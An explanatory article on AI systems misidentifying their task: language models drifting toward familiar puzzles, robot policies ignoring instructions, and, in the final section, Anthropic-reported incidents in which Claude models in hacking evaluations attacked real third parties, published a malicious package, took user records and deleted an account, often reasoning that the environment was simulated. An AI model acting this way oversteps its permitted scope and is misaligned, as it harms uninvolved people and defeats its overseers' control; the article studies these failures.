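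Jang and colleagues ran a more direct test by varying how long one model, Qwen3-32B, could reason. When they cut off its reasoning after 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and made it answer, its accuracy on altered problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 51 percent. On the original problems, its accuracy fell from 73 to 29 percent. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, it scored 36 percent on the altered problems and 57 percent on the originals. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by shortening the model's reasoning, unless they know in advance which questions are altered.

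The reasoning seems to drift toward the familiar problem. Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of reasoning with solutions to the original and altered problems, then calculated the share of paragraphs closer to the original. Accuracy held up until this share reached about 40 percent, then fell sharply. When reasoning models went wrong, the share tended to rise as the reasoning continued. The text a model has already written may be acting as evidence for the familiar task, much as a self-deluded agent's own moves do, but comparing paragraphs with solutions can't show what caused the drift.

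### Was it a typing error?

The models' behavior may be more sensible than these scores suggest. Someone who writes that two cars are driving apart and then asks when the cars will meet probably chose the wrong word, and a helpful assistant would answer the question they meant to ask.

If a model is correcting a suspected slip, as this defense holds, it should usually answer the altered problem once the user says that the problem is correct and should be taken literally. Suppose, as an invented example, that slips of this kind are ten times as common as deliberate tricks. The odds are then 10 to 1 that the user meant the familiar problem. If people who mean what they wrote are 50 times as likely to add such a statement as people who have made a slip, the odds become 5 to 1 in favor of the literal reading.

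Across the models Yan and colleagues tested, the added statement raised scores on altered problems by only about 5 points on average. o1 gained 11 points but still got most of the altered problems wrong, and Tencent's Hunyuan Turbo-S lost 2 points.

The statement sometimes made performance worse. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82 to 44 percent. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording. Asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of fairness and refused to give a definite answer. They still did not reliably notice the condition that mattered.

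Jang and colleagues got a similar result with three hints telling Qwen3-32B that the problem had no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. Its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30 percent to between 36 and 43 percent, depending on the hint. Accuracy on the original problems changed little, from 73 percent without the hints to between 70 and 76 percent with them.

Some of the errors probably come from a guess that the user made a mistake, and this guess sometimes appears in the models' written reasoning. But it can't account for most of the errors unless the models also disbelieved the users' assurances. The guess is also hard to justify in the Tower of Hanoi case, because a user wouldn't write a sentence ruling out a particular puzzle by accident.

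Another possible explanation is that nothing in the prompt indicated that the problems might be altered. To test this, Yan and colleagues added five other altered problems and their solutions to the prompt, which raised scores by about 10 points on average across nine models. Adding the original version of the same problem with its solution raised scores by 5 points, or by 12.5 when the prompt also stated that the problem was correct. With both additions, o1, the best of the nine, still reached only 49 percent.

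### Was it memory or inattention?

Memorization is a better explanation if the models have memorized a method. A model that had stored only the answer to the two-car problem would fail when the speeds changed, and models generally don't. They seem to recognize the type of problem and apply the usual method to the numbers given. This resembles task recognition from examples, except that the wording of the problem triggers it.

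The clearest evidence comes from the image problems in RoR-Bench, many of which use famous optical illusions. In one, several identical shaded diamonds seem to get darker from the top of the picture to the bottom. The original question asks about the picture as a whole, and the altered one asks about each diamond, which gets darker from bottom to top. GPT-4.5 Preview, o1 and GPT-4o had the highest scores on the original image problems, between 87 and 91 percent, and the lowest on the altered ones, between 15 and 19 percent. Yan and colleagues read the answers and found that these models were much more likely to identify the famous effect behind the picture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually didn't identify it, and they scored lower on the original problems but higher on the altered ones, between 34 and 38 percent.

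Recognizing the illusion apparently helped models answer the usual question but hurt them when the question was changed. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison isn't conclusive. The text problems show no such trade-off, since models that did better on the originals also tended to do better on the altered versions, with a correlation of about 0.72.

Overlooking the altered condition seems to explain few of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers to the puzzles in the ReasoningTrap results, since a model that overlooked the condition should fail to mention it. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B noted the conditions in 96 percent of its answers, but only 38 percent of those answers were right. By these figures, about 95 percent of its wrong answers came after it had noted the conditions. On the altered AIME problems the share was about 73 percent, so inattention could explain more of the errors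 there.

These percentages depend on one language model's judgment of what another has understood. A model can also restate a condition correctly and lose track of it 50 paragraphs later, which would be a different kind of inattention. Jang and colleagues say the models understand the conditions and then override them, but the evidence shows only that the conditions appeared in the text. The experiments with task vectors showed that a prompt can contain correct evidence for one task while the network's internal state directs it to another. Neither study of altered problems looked for such a state.

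### Newer models and Humanity's First Exam

These results all come from early-2025 models, and newer ones are better at trick questions. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and deliberately misleading wording. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7 percent. The benchmark's makers used to state on its website that this average beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9 percent, but they have since crossed that statement out.

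Getting such questions right every time is harder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 families, each with a newly written question and three close variants. The researchers kept a new question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries, people could solve it without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

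The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, while human raters averaged 90.8 percent. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the stricter score counts a family only if the model answers all four of its questions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that score the five models averaged 85.8 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent.

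If a model got each answer right with an independent probability of 97 percent, it would complete only about 61 percent of families. The leading models do much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families, whereas random errors would be spread more evenly. Some families evidently stay hard for a model even when the questions are repeated or reworded.

Most of that difficulty is visual, with errors of perception accounting for 73 percent of wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, these errors include misjudged positions, directions or paths, which make up 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, which make up 23 percent. A model that miscounts the coffee mugs without steam in a picture has usually understood what it is supposed to count.

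That leaves 27 percent of the errors for every other cause, including mistaking a question for a familiar one. This mistake could account for more than 27 percent, because a model that expects a famous illusion may also misreport what is in the picture. Two categories of question come closest to testing for it. In one, which has 13 families, the instructions require a model to suppress its natural response. In the other, which has 8, the model must manipulate symbols by rule and ignore their meaning. But the exam doesn't pair each question with a famous original, so a wrong answer in these categories could have another cause.

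Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones. This is consistent with the harm Jang and colleagues measured, because most of the exam's questions have no well-known solution for a model to drift toward. To test whether newer models have stopped drifting, a researcher would have to give them original and altered versions of the same problems, several times each, and vary how long they reason.

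## Robots that follow the scene and ignore the instruction

The altered puzzles misled language models because they were worded like familiar ones. A robot can make a similar mistake when its surroundings resemble a scene from training. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and output a robot's movements. Developers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations.

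If nearly every demonstration in a scene came with the same instruction, a robot can learn to identify the task from the scene alone. It may then do the task it associates with that scene, even when the user asks for a different one.

### Why training can leave the words unread

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain this with the conditional entropy H(ℓ | v), which measures how uncertain the instruction ℓ remains once the image v is known. It limits how much information the instruction and the action a can share beyond what the image already gives:

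I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If each scene has only one instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero and the words add nothing. Bayes' rule gives the consequence for the policy:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

When the image nearly determines the instruction, both probabilities in the fraction are close to 1, so the policy given the image and instruction is nearly p(a | v), the policy given the image alone.

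An image-only policy therefore fits the demonstrations about as well as one that also uses the instruction, much as a task encoder can do well on recordings by recognizing who made them. But the formula covers only the pairs of image and instruction that occurred in training. Two policies that act the same on all of those pairs can still act differently when a familiar scene comes with a new instruction.

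LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, has four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, nearly every scene has a single task. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene. Lian and colleagues trained a model on images alone, and it succeeded on 90.2 percent of Spatial trials, 99.6 percent of Object trials and 86.0 percent of Long trials. The same model trained with instructions scored 97.8, 98.8 and 92.0 percent. On Goal, the model trained with instructions scored 97.4 percent, while the image-only model scored 9.8 percent, about what a robot would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

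This shows that three of the suites don't require instructions, but a model trained with instructions might still use them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested trained models without instructions. Average success fell from 97.1 to 69.1 percent for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9 to 51.7 percent for π0.5, and from 94.2 to 18.5 percent for π0. Models trained for the same benchmark evidently differ a lot in how much they rely on the instructions.

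### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with slightly shifted objects. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the test tasks more substantially. The table gives the lowest and highest average success rates among the four suites.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LIBERO) | 93–99% | 82–98% | 93–98% |
| Color, texture or size of objects | 81–98% | 79–95% | 92–98% |
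| Reworded instruction | 96–98% | 82–97% | 93–97% |
| Background | 0–98% | 27–60% | 46–73% |
| Position of objects | 0% | 0% | 8–38% |
| Different target or action | 0% | 0% | 0–1% |

High scores on reworded instructions are weak evidence of understanding, since a robot that never reads its instructions would also score high. The failures on moved objects show that the arm went to a memorized place, but they don't show that the models ignored the words, because the instruction stayed the same.

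Zhou and colleagues also ran more direct tests on the task of putting salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot grasped at the empty spot. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was "xxx". A robot that was checking its instruction against the scene should have behaved differently, although carrying on as usual might be a reasonable guess when there is no correct way to complete the request.

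*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven types of change. New camera angles and new starting positions for the arm lowered success the most. New camera angles lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97.1 to 59.7 percent and π0's from 94.2 to 15.8 percent, while new starting positions lowered them to 37.2 and 6.6 percent. With altered object layouts, the two models scored 77.1 and 70.4 percent. Both stayed above 76 percent with noisy images, new lighting and new backgrounds. Rewording the instruction lowered success by an average of 25.3 points across the ten models, the second-smallest drop among the seven types of change.

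When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as it had with the instruction. They report a large drop only on the Long suite. Fang and colleagues found instead that the same kind of model kept 85.0 percent on Long and fell to 10.0 percent on Goal. Lian and colleagues' image-only results and the argument from entropy both match Fang and colleagues' pattern.

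### Asking for a different object

A clearer test is to keep a familiar scene but ask the robot for a different object in it. Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", among other substitutions. Success rates fell almost to zero, and OpenVLA-OFT tended to carry out the original task.

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, from such requests. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2 percent of trials and the original one in 60.9 percent, averaged over the benchmark's four suites. Removing the original object from the scenes of one suite raised the average success of three models from 20 to 40 percent. The robots could therefore do some of the requested tasks but did the familiar one instead when its object was present.

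In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and physical robots. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

| Model | Setting | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 0.5% | 90.9% |
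| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5 | Physical robot | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Physical robot | 3.3% | 90.8% |

*MESA* (2026) proposes measuring instruction following separately from manual skill by dividing the number of correct completions by the number of completions of any feasible task. If the original task is the only alternative counted, π0.5 scores about 14 percent in simulation and 7 percent on the physical robot.

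The instruction still has some effect on these models. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate on the Object suite fell from 98.2 to 64.9 percent. Simple classifiers could also identify the requested object from the internal states of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with almost perfect accuracy. In the task-vector experiments, changing a language model's internal record of its task changed what it did, but these robots usually acted on the familiar object even though they had a correct internal record of the requested one.

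Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that some models respond to the instruction but go to the wrong place. They asked six models for a different object in an unchanged scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location from the scene's original task. The three π models usually went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scene. This may be compatible with Jiang and colleagues' results for π0.5, because the original task's object may be at that location in the current scene.

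### Rewarding actions that depend on the instruction

Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, changes the training objective. It aims to maximize

log [ π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v) ] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The left side is zero if the instruction doesn't change the action's probability, and about 2.3 if it makes the action ten times as probable. The right side expresses the same quantity in terms of how much easier it is to guess the instruction from the image and the action than from the image alone.

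To estimate these terms, LangForce adds 64 learned "action queries" between the vision-language model and the network that generates movements. The movement network receives only the queries' internal states. Each item in the model's input can draw only on earlier items, so their order controls what the queries contain:

- image, queries, instruction: the queries can use only the image
- image, instruction, queries: the queries can use both

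Training runs both orders with shared weights and minimizes

0.7 × L_full + 0.3 × L_image − 0.1 × L_ratio

L_full and L_image are the errors in reproducing the demonstrated movement with and without the instruction. L_ratio measures how much better the model predicts the instruction's words from the image and the queries than from the image alone. After training, the robot uses only the order that includes the instruction, so the method adds no computation when the robot runs.

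The practical version departs from the theory because L_ratio uses the queries from the image-only order, and these can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks. The term may make the model represent task-relevant details more clearly, but it doesn't directly measure what the action reveals about the instruction.

LangForce still raised average success from 55.2 to 66.5 percent on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks that look different from the training recordings. Adding the queries alone gave 57.5 percent. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, average success rose from 47.8 to 52.6 percent. A physical arm that had to pick out one of four vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, up from 71. With a red block, whose color was missing from the robot's own demonstrations, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, up from 2. However, none of these tests gave the robot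 a new task in a scene that had always been paired with a different one, so they don't show how well LangForce corrects that failure.

### Correcting the movement as the robot acts

Other remedies leave the trained model unchanged. Fang and colleagues compute one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

a = a_image + ω (a_full − a_image)

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy. With ω = 1.5 and a separately trained image-only model, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-CF rose from 13.2 to 21.7 percent, and the robot touched the requested object in 46.3 percent of trials, up from 30.8 percent. On a physical arm, success rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

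Exaggerating the whole effect of the instruction can also strengthen the robot's tendency to reach for a memorized place. Zhang and colleagues therefore separated two routes by which words affect π0.5's movements. In the first, the object's name influences how the model processes the image, which then guides the arm. In the second, the movement network reads the instruction directly. In 200 trials with moved objects, π0.5 reached the requested object 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. When the objects were in their usual places, π0.5 still reached the right one in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked.

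π0.5 generates a movement by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps, each in a predicted direction v. Zhang and colleagues measure how v changes when they block each route, then use

v_new = v + a × v_image − b × v_direct

This strengthens the effect of the image route and removes the effect of the direct route (b = 1). On LIBERO-PRO's Object suite with moved objects, the success rate rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent, with little loss on the original tasks.

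### Scenes with several possible tasks

These results may reflect a flaw in LIBERO's training data more than a weakness in the models, because a robot that learned only one task per scene never needed its instructions. The Goal suite, which has ten tasks in one scene, supports this objection, since models succeed there almost every time with instructions and about one time in ten without them. Yet on LIBERO-PRO's altered version of that suite, all three models scored zero when the task changed.

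In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more thoroughly by training nine models on 75 tasks across only six kinds of scene. The entropy of the task given the scene is 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 bits for LIBERO, nearly all of it from the Goal suite. They counted a robot as correct if it chose the right object or step, even if it then fumbled the action. The table covers two families of scenes, one about spatial relations such as "to the left of" and one about attributes such as color and shape.

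| Test | π0.5, relations | π0.5, attributes | π0, relations | π0, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 99.1% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 95.6% |
| Objects swapped | 45.5% | 77.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| New combinations of familiar words | 58.0% | 32.4% | 4.1% | 36.3% |
| Both changes | 44.9% | 34.2% | 15.7% | 35.2% |

With a blank instruction, π0.5 scored only about 16 percent on the training-like tests in both families. Training on several tasks per scene had clearly taught it to use the words, so the objection is right about the simplest form of the failure. But the models seem to have learned many instructions as labels for memorized movements. The entropy argument suggests that this happens when each instruction always goes with the same place in a scene. The model can then predict where to reach from the words, so training does little to make it look for the object.

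The remedies did badly here. In the attribute scenes, LangForce scored 18.6 percent on new combinations, against 31.1 percent for a comparable model without it, and neither worked with swapped objects. Exaggerating the instruction's effect with a scale of 1.5 cut π0.5's score on tests similar to its training from 93.6 to 43.6 percent. Guo and colleagues suggest that when a scene allows many tasks, a prediction made without the instruction is mostly a guess, so subtracting it adds noise.

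### More varied data and newer models

Whether more data helps depends on what varies in it. Guo and colleagues doubled the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50, which raised π0.5's score on new combinations only from 33.5 to 37.8 percent. Using five phrasings of each instruction instead of one barely changed that score, but it raised the score for both changes together from 41.5 to 53.0 percent. They didn't vary the layouts in training, which would be the most direct way to stop a model from memorizing places.

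A few demonstrations of a neglected task can help. In Fang and colleagues' physical tests, π0.5 never put a cup in a basket when all its demonstrations in that scene were of another task. With two demonstrations of the basket task, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. Two demonstrations helped less with picking the rightmost of three identical cups, where its success rose from 0 to 2 in 10. Pooling many narrow datasets may not be enough. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces such shortcuts to low variety within each dataset and large differences between datasets.

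Newer models score much better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent overall and 91.2 percent on reworded instructions. But those instructions still describe the scene's usual task, so the scores don't measure whether the model would follow a different request. Guo and colleagues note that π0.7, the successor to π0.5, reportedly follows instructions better after training on more diverse data, though they did not test it.

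## Claude models that took real systems for test systems

In the four Claude incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026, the instruction was wrong about the deployment setting. It said the models had no internet access, but they did. A robot that reaches for the wrong can, by contrast, has usually received a correct instruction.

The models were working on capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure hacking skill. In each exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope or limited where the model could look. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

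The main evidence of how each model judged its setting is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out between actions. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found six of them in a review of about 141,000 test runs and the seventh among transcripts that the review had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

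### What the models concluded

Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, because a document in the exercise indicated that someone at the fictional company would install a package of that name. It first reasoned that doing this on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided the internet it had reached was simulated, partly because it didn't recognize the certificate authorities behind its connections and partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. The model mistook the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise, and it used credentials from one of these systems to enter that company's database.

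An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the exercise automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model reasoned for about 50,000 tokens about whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then assumed neighboring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Later it recognized the name of a real company and stopped.

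In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs, it failed to find the flag, discovered the real company's website and attacked that instead. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. In its chain of thought, it described the site and its users as real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach the site.

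In the remaining incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine. It never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87 percent of reasoning passages and considered that they might belong to someone unrelated in 1 percent.

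Mythos 5 and the research model therefore misjudged whether the systems were real, while the two Opus models misjudged whether they had permission to attack them. Permission is harder to infer from observation, because a server responds the same way whether or not its owner has agreed to the attack. More probing can't establish permission, so the model has to learn it from the operator, the owner or a notice on the system.

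### Two accounts of the same runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributes most of what happened to the models' false belief that they were working on test systems. It describes the incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' values, where the harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The prompt had ruled out internet access, and the exercise was designed to have the models attack. Test networks also often include realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong.

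This defense has some merit. Suppose a model thinks that only one such test in 1,000 has internet access by mistake. Ten independent clues, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would multiply the odds that the internet is real by 1,024, making them about even. A model that mistook its first few real websites for simulated ones would therefore have been reasoning well.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this account. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The revised account names two faults, biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

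The two accounts predict different behavior once a model learns that the system is real. If a false belief was the whole cause, the model should stop. The same test distinguishes a misidentified task from a wrong goal. Anthropic could run it by resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded session, often with edited evidence, to see what changes.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

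Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system. It showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1 percent. It described 72 percent as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27 percent was real.

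Part of this gap is understandable. The fresh copies had not read the prompt, so they had no reason to expect a simulation. They were also answering a direct question, while the 1 percent figure counts only what the model volunteered. But Mythos 5's strong expectation should have weakened as contrary evidence accumulated, and it did not weaken over a run of almost 1,900 actions.

A perfect replica of the internet would produce the same outputs as the real one, so no output can change the odds between them. A careful reasoner would therefore compare the chance that someone built a replica of the whole internet for one exercise with the chance that someone left a connection open. Mythos 5 instead tended to treat signs of realism as evidence of an elaborate simulation. Its argument from the date also fails, because the run took place in 2026 and the real internet would have shown the same year.

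Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it said they might in about 88 percent of its answers. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

The share jumped back to about 40 percent after the second of two compactions. A compaction replaces a model's record of its work so far with a summary, which frees up space for more work. If the model had been weighing the evidence, shortening the record should not have changed its view so abruptly. The earlier fall resembles the growing certainty of a self-deluded agent that takes its own actions as evidence.

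Answers to other follow-up questions gave more direct signs of bias. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 percent of answers by default and in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases it took back the admission and asserted that everything was simulated, and in 7 percent it stopped or reduced its actions.

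In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. Asked why it was proceeding, it called this figure a lazy hedge and, without any new evidence, lowered it to between 1 and 2 percent. Even the lower figure would not justify an attack if hitting a real company is 100 times as bad as failing the exercise. Like the clothing classifier that repeated its first guess, the model acted only on the setting it considered most likely, but the stakes were much higher.

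Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down, using a tool that turns a network's internal activity into short English descriptions. These descriptions can contain made-up details. Of 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 had descriptions indicating that it was real, which Anthropic considers only weak evidence. If the descriptions are accurate, Mythos 5 resembled the robots whose internal states correctly recorded the requested object while the arm reached for another.

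### What stopped Mythos 5

The resampling experiments began at two points, one before any harmful action and one just before the model committed to publishing the package. Anthropic edited the preceding output to make the environment look more real or more fake, then let the model continue for five turns. At the later point, signs of reality raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted against outside systems in about 45 percent of runs. At the earlier point, it did so in 74 to 89 percent of runs, and the edits had no significant effect. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at the real index or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

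Anthropic also did reruns with an added line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. In those reruns the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 percent it looked for a simulated place to upload it. This suggests that the belief did make a difference, although the previous result alone would suggest otherwise.

Both results make sense if Mythos 5 stopped only when it was certain. On this reading, its belief about whether the system was real did control its actions, but it needed near-proof that the system was real before it would hold back, and almost no evidence that it was simulated before it would attack. The false-belief account would then be partly right, because Mythos 5 did drop its original plan when it learned the truth, but that account leaves out the uneven standard of proof that made the model reckless. It should have stopped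 once it saw that the system might be real, just as someone who hears a noise behind a shooting target should lower the gun without waiting to be certain that a person is there.

Another experiment reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in its context, the model stopped immediately in 90 percent of reruns. It stopped in 55 percent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45 percent with two turns, and 40 percent with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The other two incidents that Anthropic examined in depth showed the same pattern. This suggests that stating the scope only once, at the start of a 30-hour task, would have little effect near the end.

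These reruns share a weakness with most of the evidence here. They start from a transcript in which the model is already moving toward an attack, so they partly measure its tendency to continue the transcript. A language model also simulated the tool outputs in the longer reruns, and other language models graded the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates, since a badly calibrated grader should distort both conditions in a similar way.

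### The research model that stopped

In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, because the internal research model had realized without prompting that its target was real and had ended its attack. Resampling weakened the support for this. In reruns that began where the model had recognized the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

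The experiment didn't measure whether this rate holds over a longer run. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, about half of all runs would stop within 120 actions and about 94 percent within 500. If instead a run that continues once is more likely to continue again, many would never stop. Anthropic raises both possibilities and doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

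Whether the model stopped depended on whether it took the situation to be real. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the rate of stopping fell to zero. The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's next passage of reasoning. The model stopped in every rerun when they wrote that the situation was real, in 14 percent when they wrote a neutral opening, and in none when they wrote that it was a simulation. Supplying the correct belief changed the model's behavior, so by that test it had misidentified its setting.

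It had also weighed the evidence unfairly in reaching that view. Separate copies judged that 66 percent of the evidence from its long deliberation pointed to the real internet. The model itself had labeled only 31 percent that way. It had labeled 38 percent as signs of a simulation and 24 percent as ambiguous, and took no stance on the rest. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5, because the model was openly considering the question. Some of the evidence was also mixed. A well-known public storage location was missing, and some replies arrived implausibly fast. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model again settled on a simulation 75 percent of the time.

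The model afterwards admitted the bias, at least in part, in every answer. The question may have prompted these admissions, because it told the model that it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away evidence against one, and language models often agree with such suggestions. The model went on to conclude in only 28 percent of the answers that the environment was real.

Two further experiments suggest that the pressure came from the task itself. When Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, it never attacked them, but it always looked for another target that might be simulated. When the instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. In reruns that began later, when it was deliberating about the internet, it ended the task within ten turns 40 percent of the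 time. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to end its task, but the mechanism for doing so was broken. Giving a model a working way to give up may be an easier safeguard than improving its ability to infer what is real, because a model that can stop is under less pressure to find a target.

### A real company, assumed to have agreed

Opus 4.7's behavior needs a different explanation, because the model never mistook its target for a fake. Anthropic asked it at various points whether the company was a real operating business, and it said yes in 89 percent of answers. Anthropic also asked whether it was authorized to access the system, and it said yes in 75 percent of answers and was unsure in the rest.

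The researchers then reran the attack with two kinds of added cue. The realism cue was a domain record showing that the business had existed for years. The authorization cues were a banner in the site's output and a note from the operator, both prohibiting access.

| Cue added | Only read public pages or user data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | No action against the site |
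|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Domain record | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| "Not permitted" banner | 21% | 2% | 77% |
| Operator's note | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The domain record made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model already knew that the company was real. The banner cut the more serious actions from 21 to 2 percent. Unlike Mythos 5, which continued despite strong but incomplete evidence, Opus 4.7 responded to a notice that a more suspicious model could have dismissed as part of the game. Opus 4.7 seems to have kept attacking because it mistakenly believed it had permission.

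Even so, the model had not examined the belief carefully. In reruns of key moments, its reasoning included questions about who owned the site or had authorized the attack only 1.5 percent of the time. When Anthropic asked it to assign probabilities to three explanations, it gave an average of 47 percent to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organizers, 27 percent to a system built for the exercise, and 25 percent to a real company with no connection to it. A one-in-four chance of attacking an unconnected company is a reason to stop and ask, and the model could have avoided the harm if something had prompted it to consider that estimate before acting.

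### Replications in simulation

To find out how common this behavior is, Anthropic built exercises on a simulated internet and misconfigured them so that the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. These actions included faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system.

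In every harmful run, the model reasoned as if at least part of its environment was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it thought the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors. No model did severe harm while stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real.

These beliefs were correct, since the replications were simulations. A model that notices an artificial message, concludes that nobody can be hurt and plays along still counts toward the 82, 31 or 33 percent, even though it was right about its setting. The auditing model that ran the scenarios was also trying to provoke bad behavior. We can therefore tell from the rates that Mythos 5 was worse than its successors under the same conditions, but they are a poor estimate of how often any of the three would attack a real company. We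 also can't tell from them whether the models attacked because they believed they were in a simulation, or came to believe it because they wanted to finish the task.

That belief may come from training. Claude models practice in many simulated environments, so a model that concludes "this is simulated" during training is usually right. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean toward this conclusion whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that its environment was simulated. In one, it paid with a coworker's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The behavior became rarer as training went on, which is evidence against training having steadily rewarded it.

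Anthropic prepared impossible training tasks that rewarded only accepting failure, but left them out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they would make the model lazy. It now calls the omission a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8.

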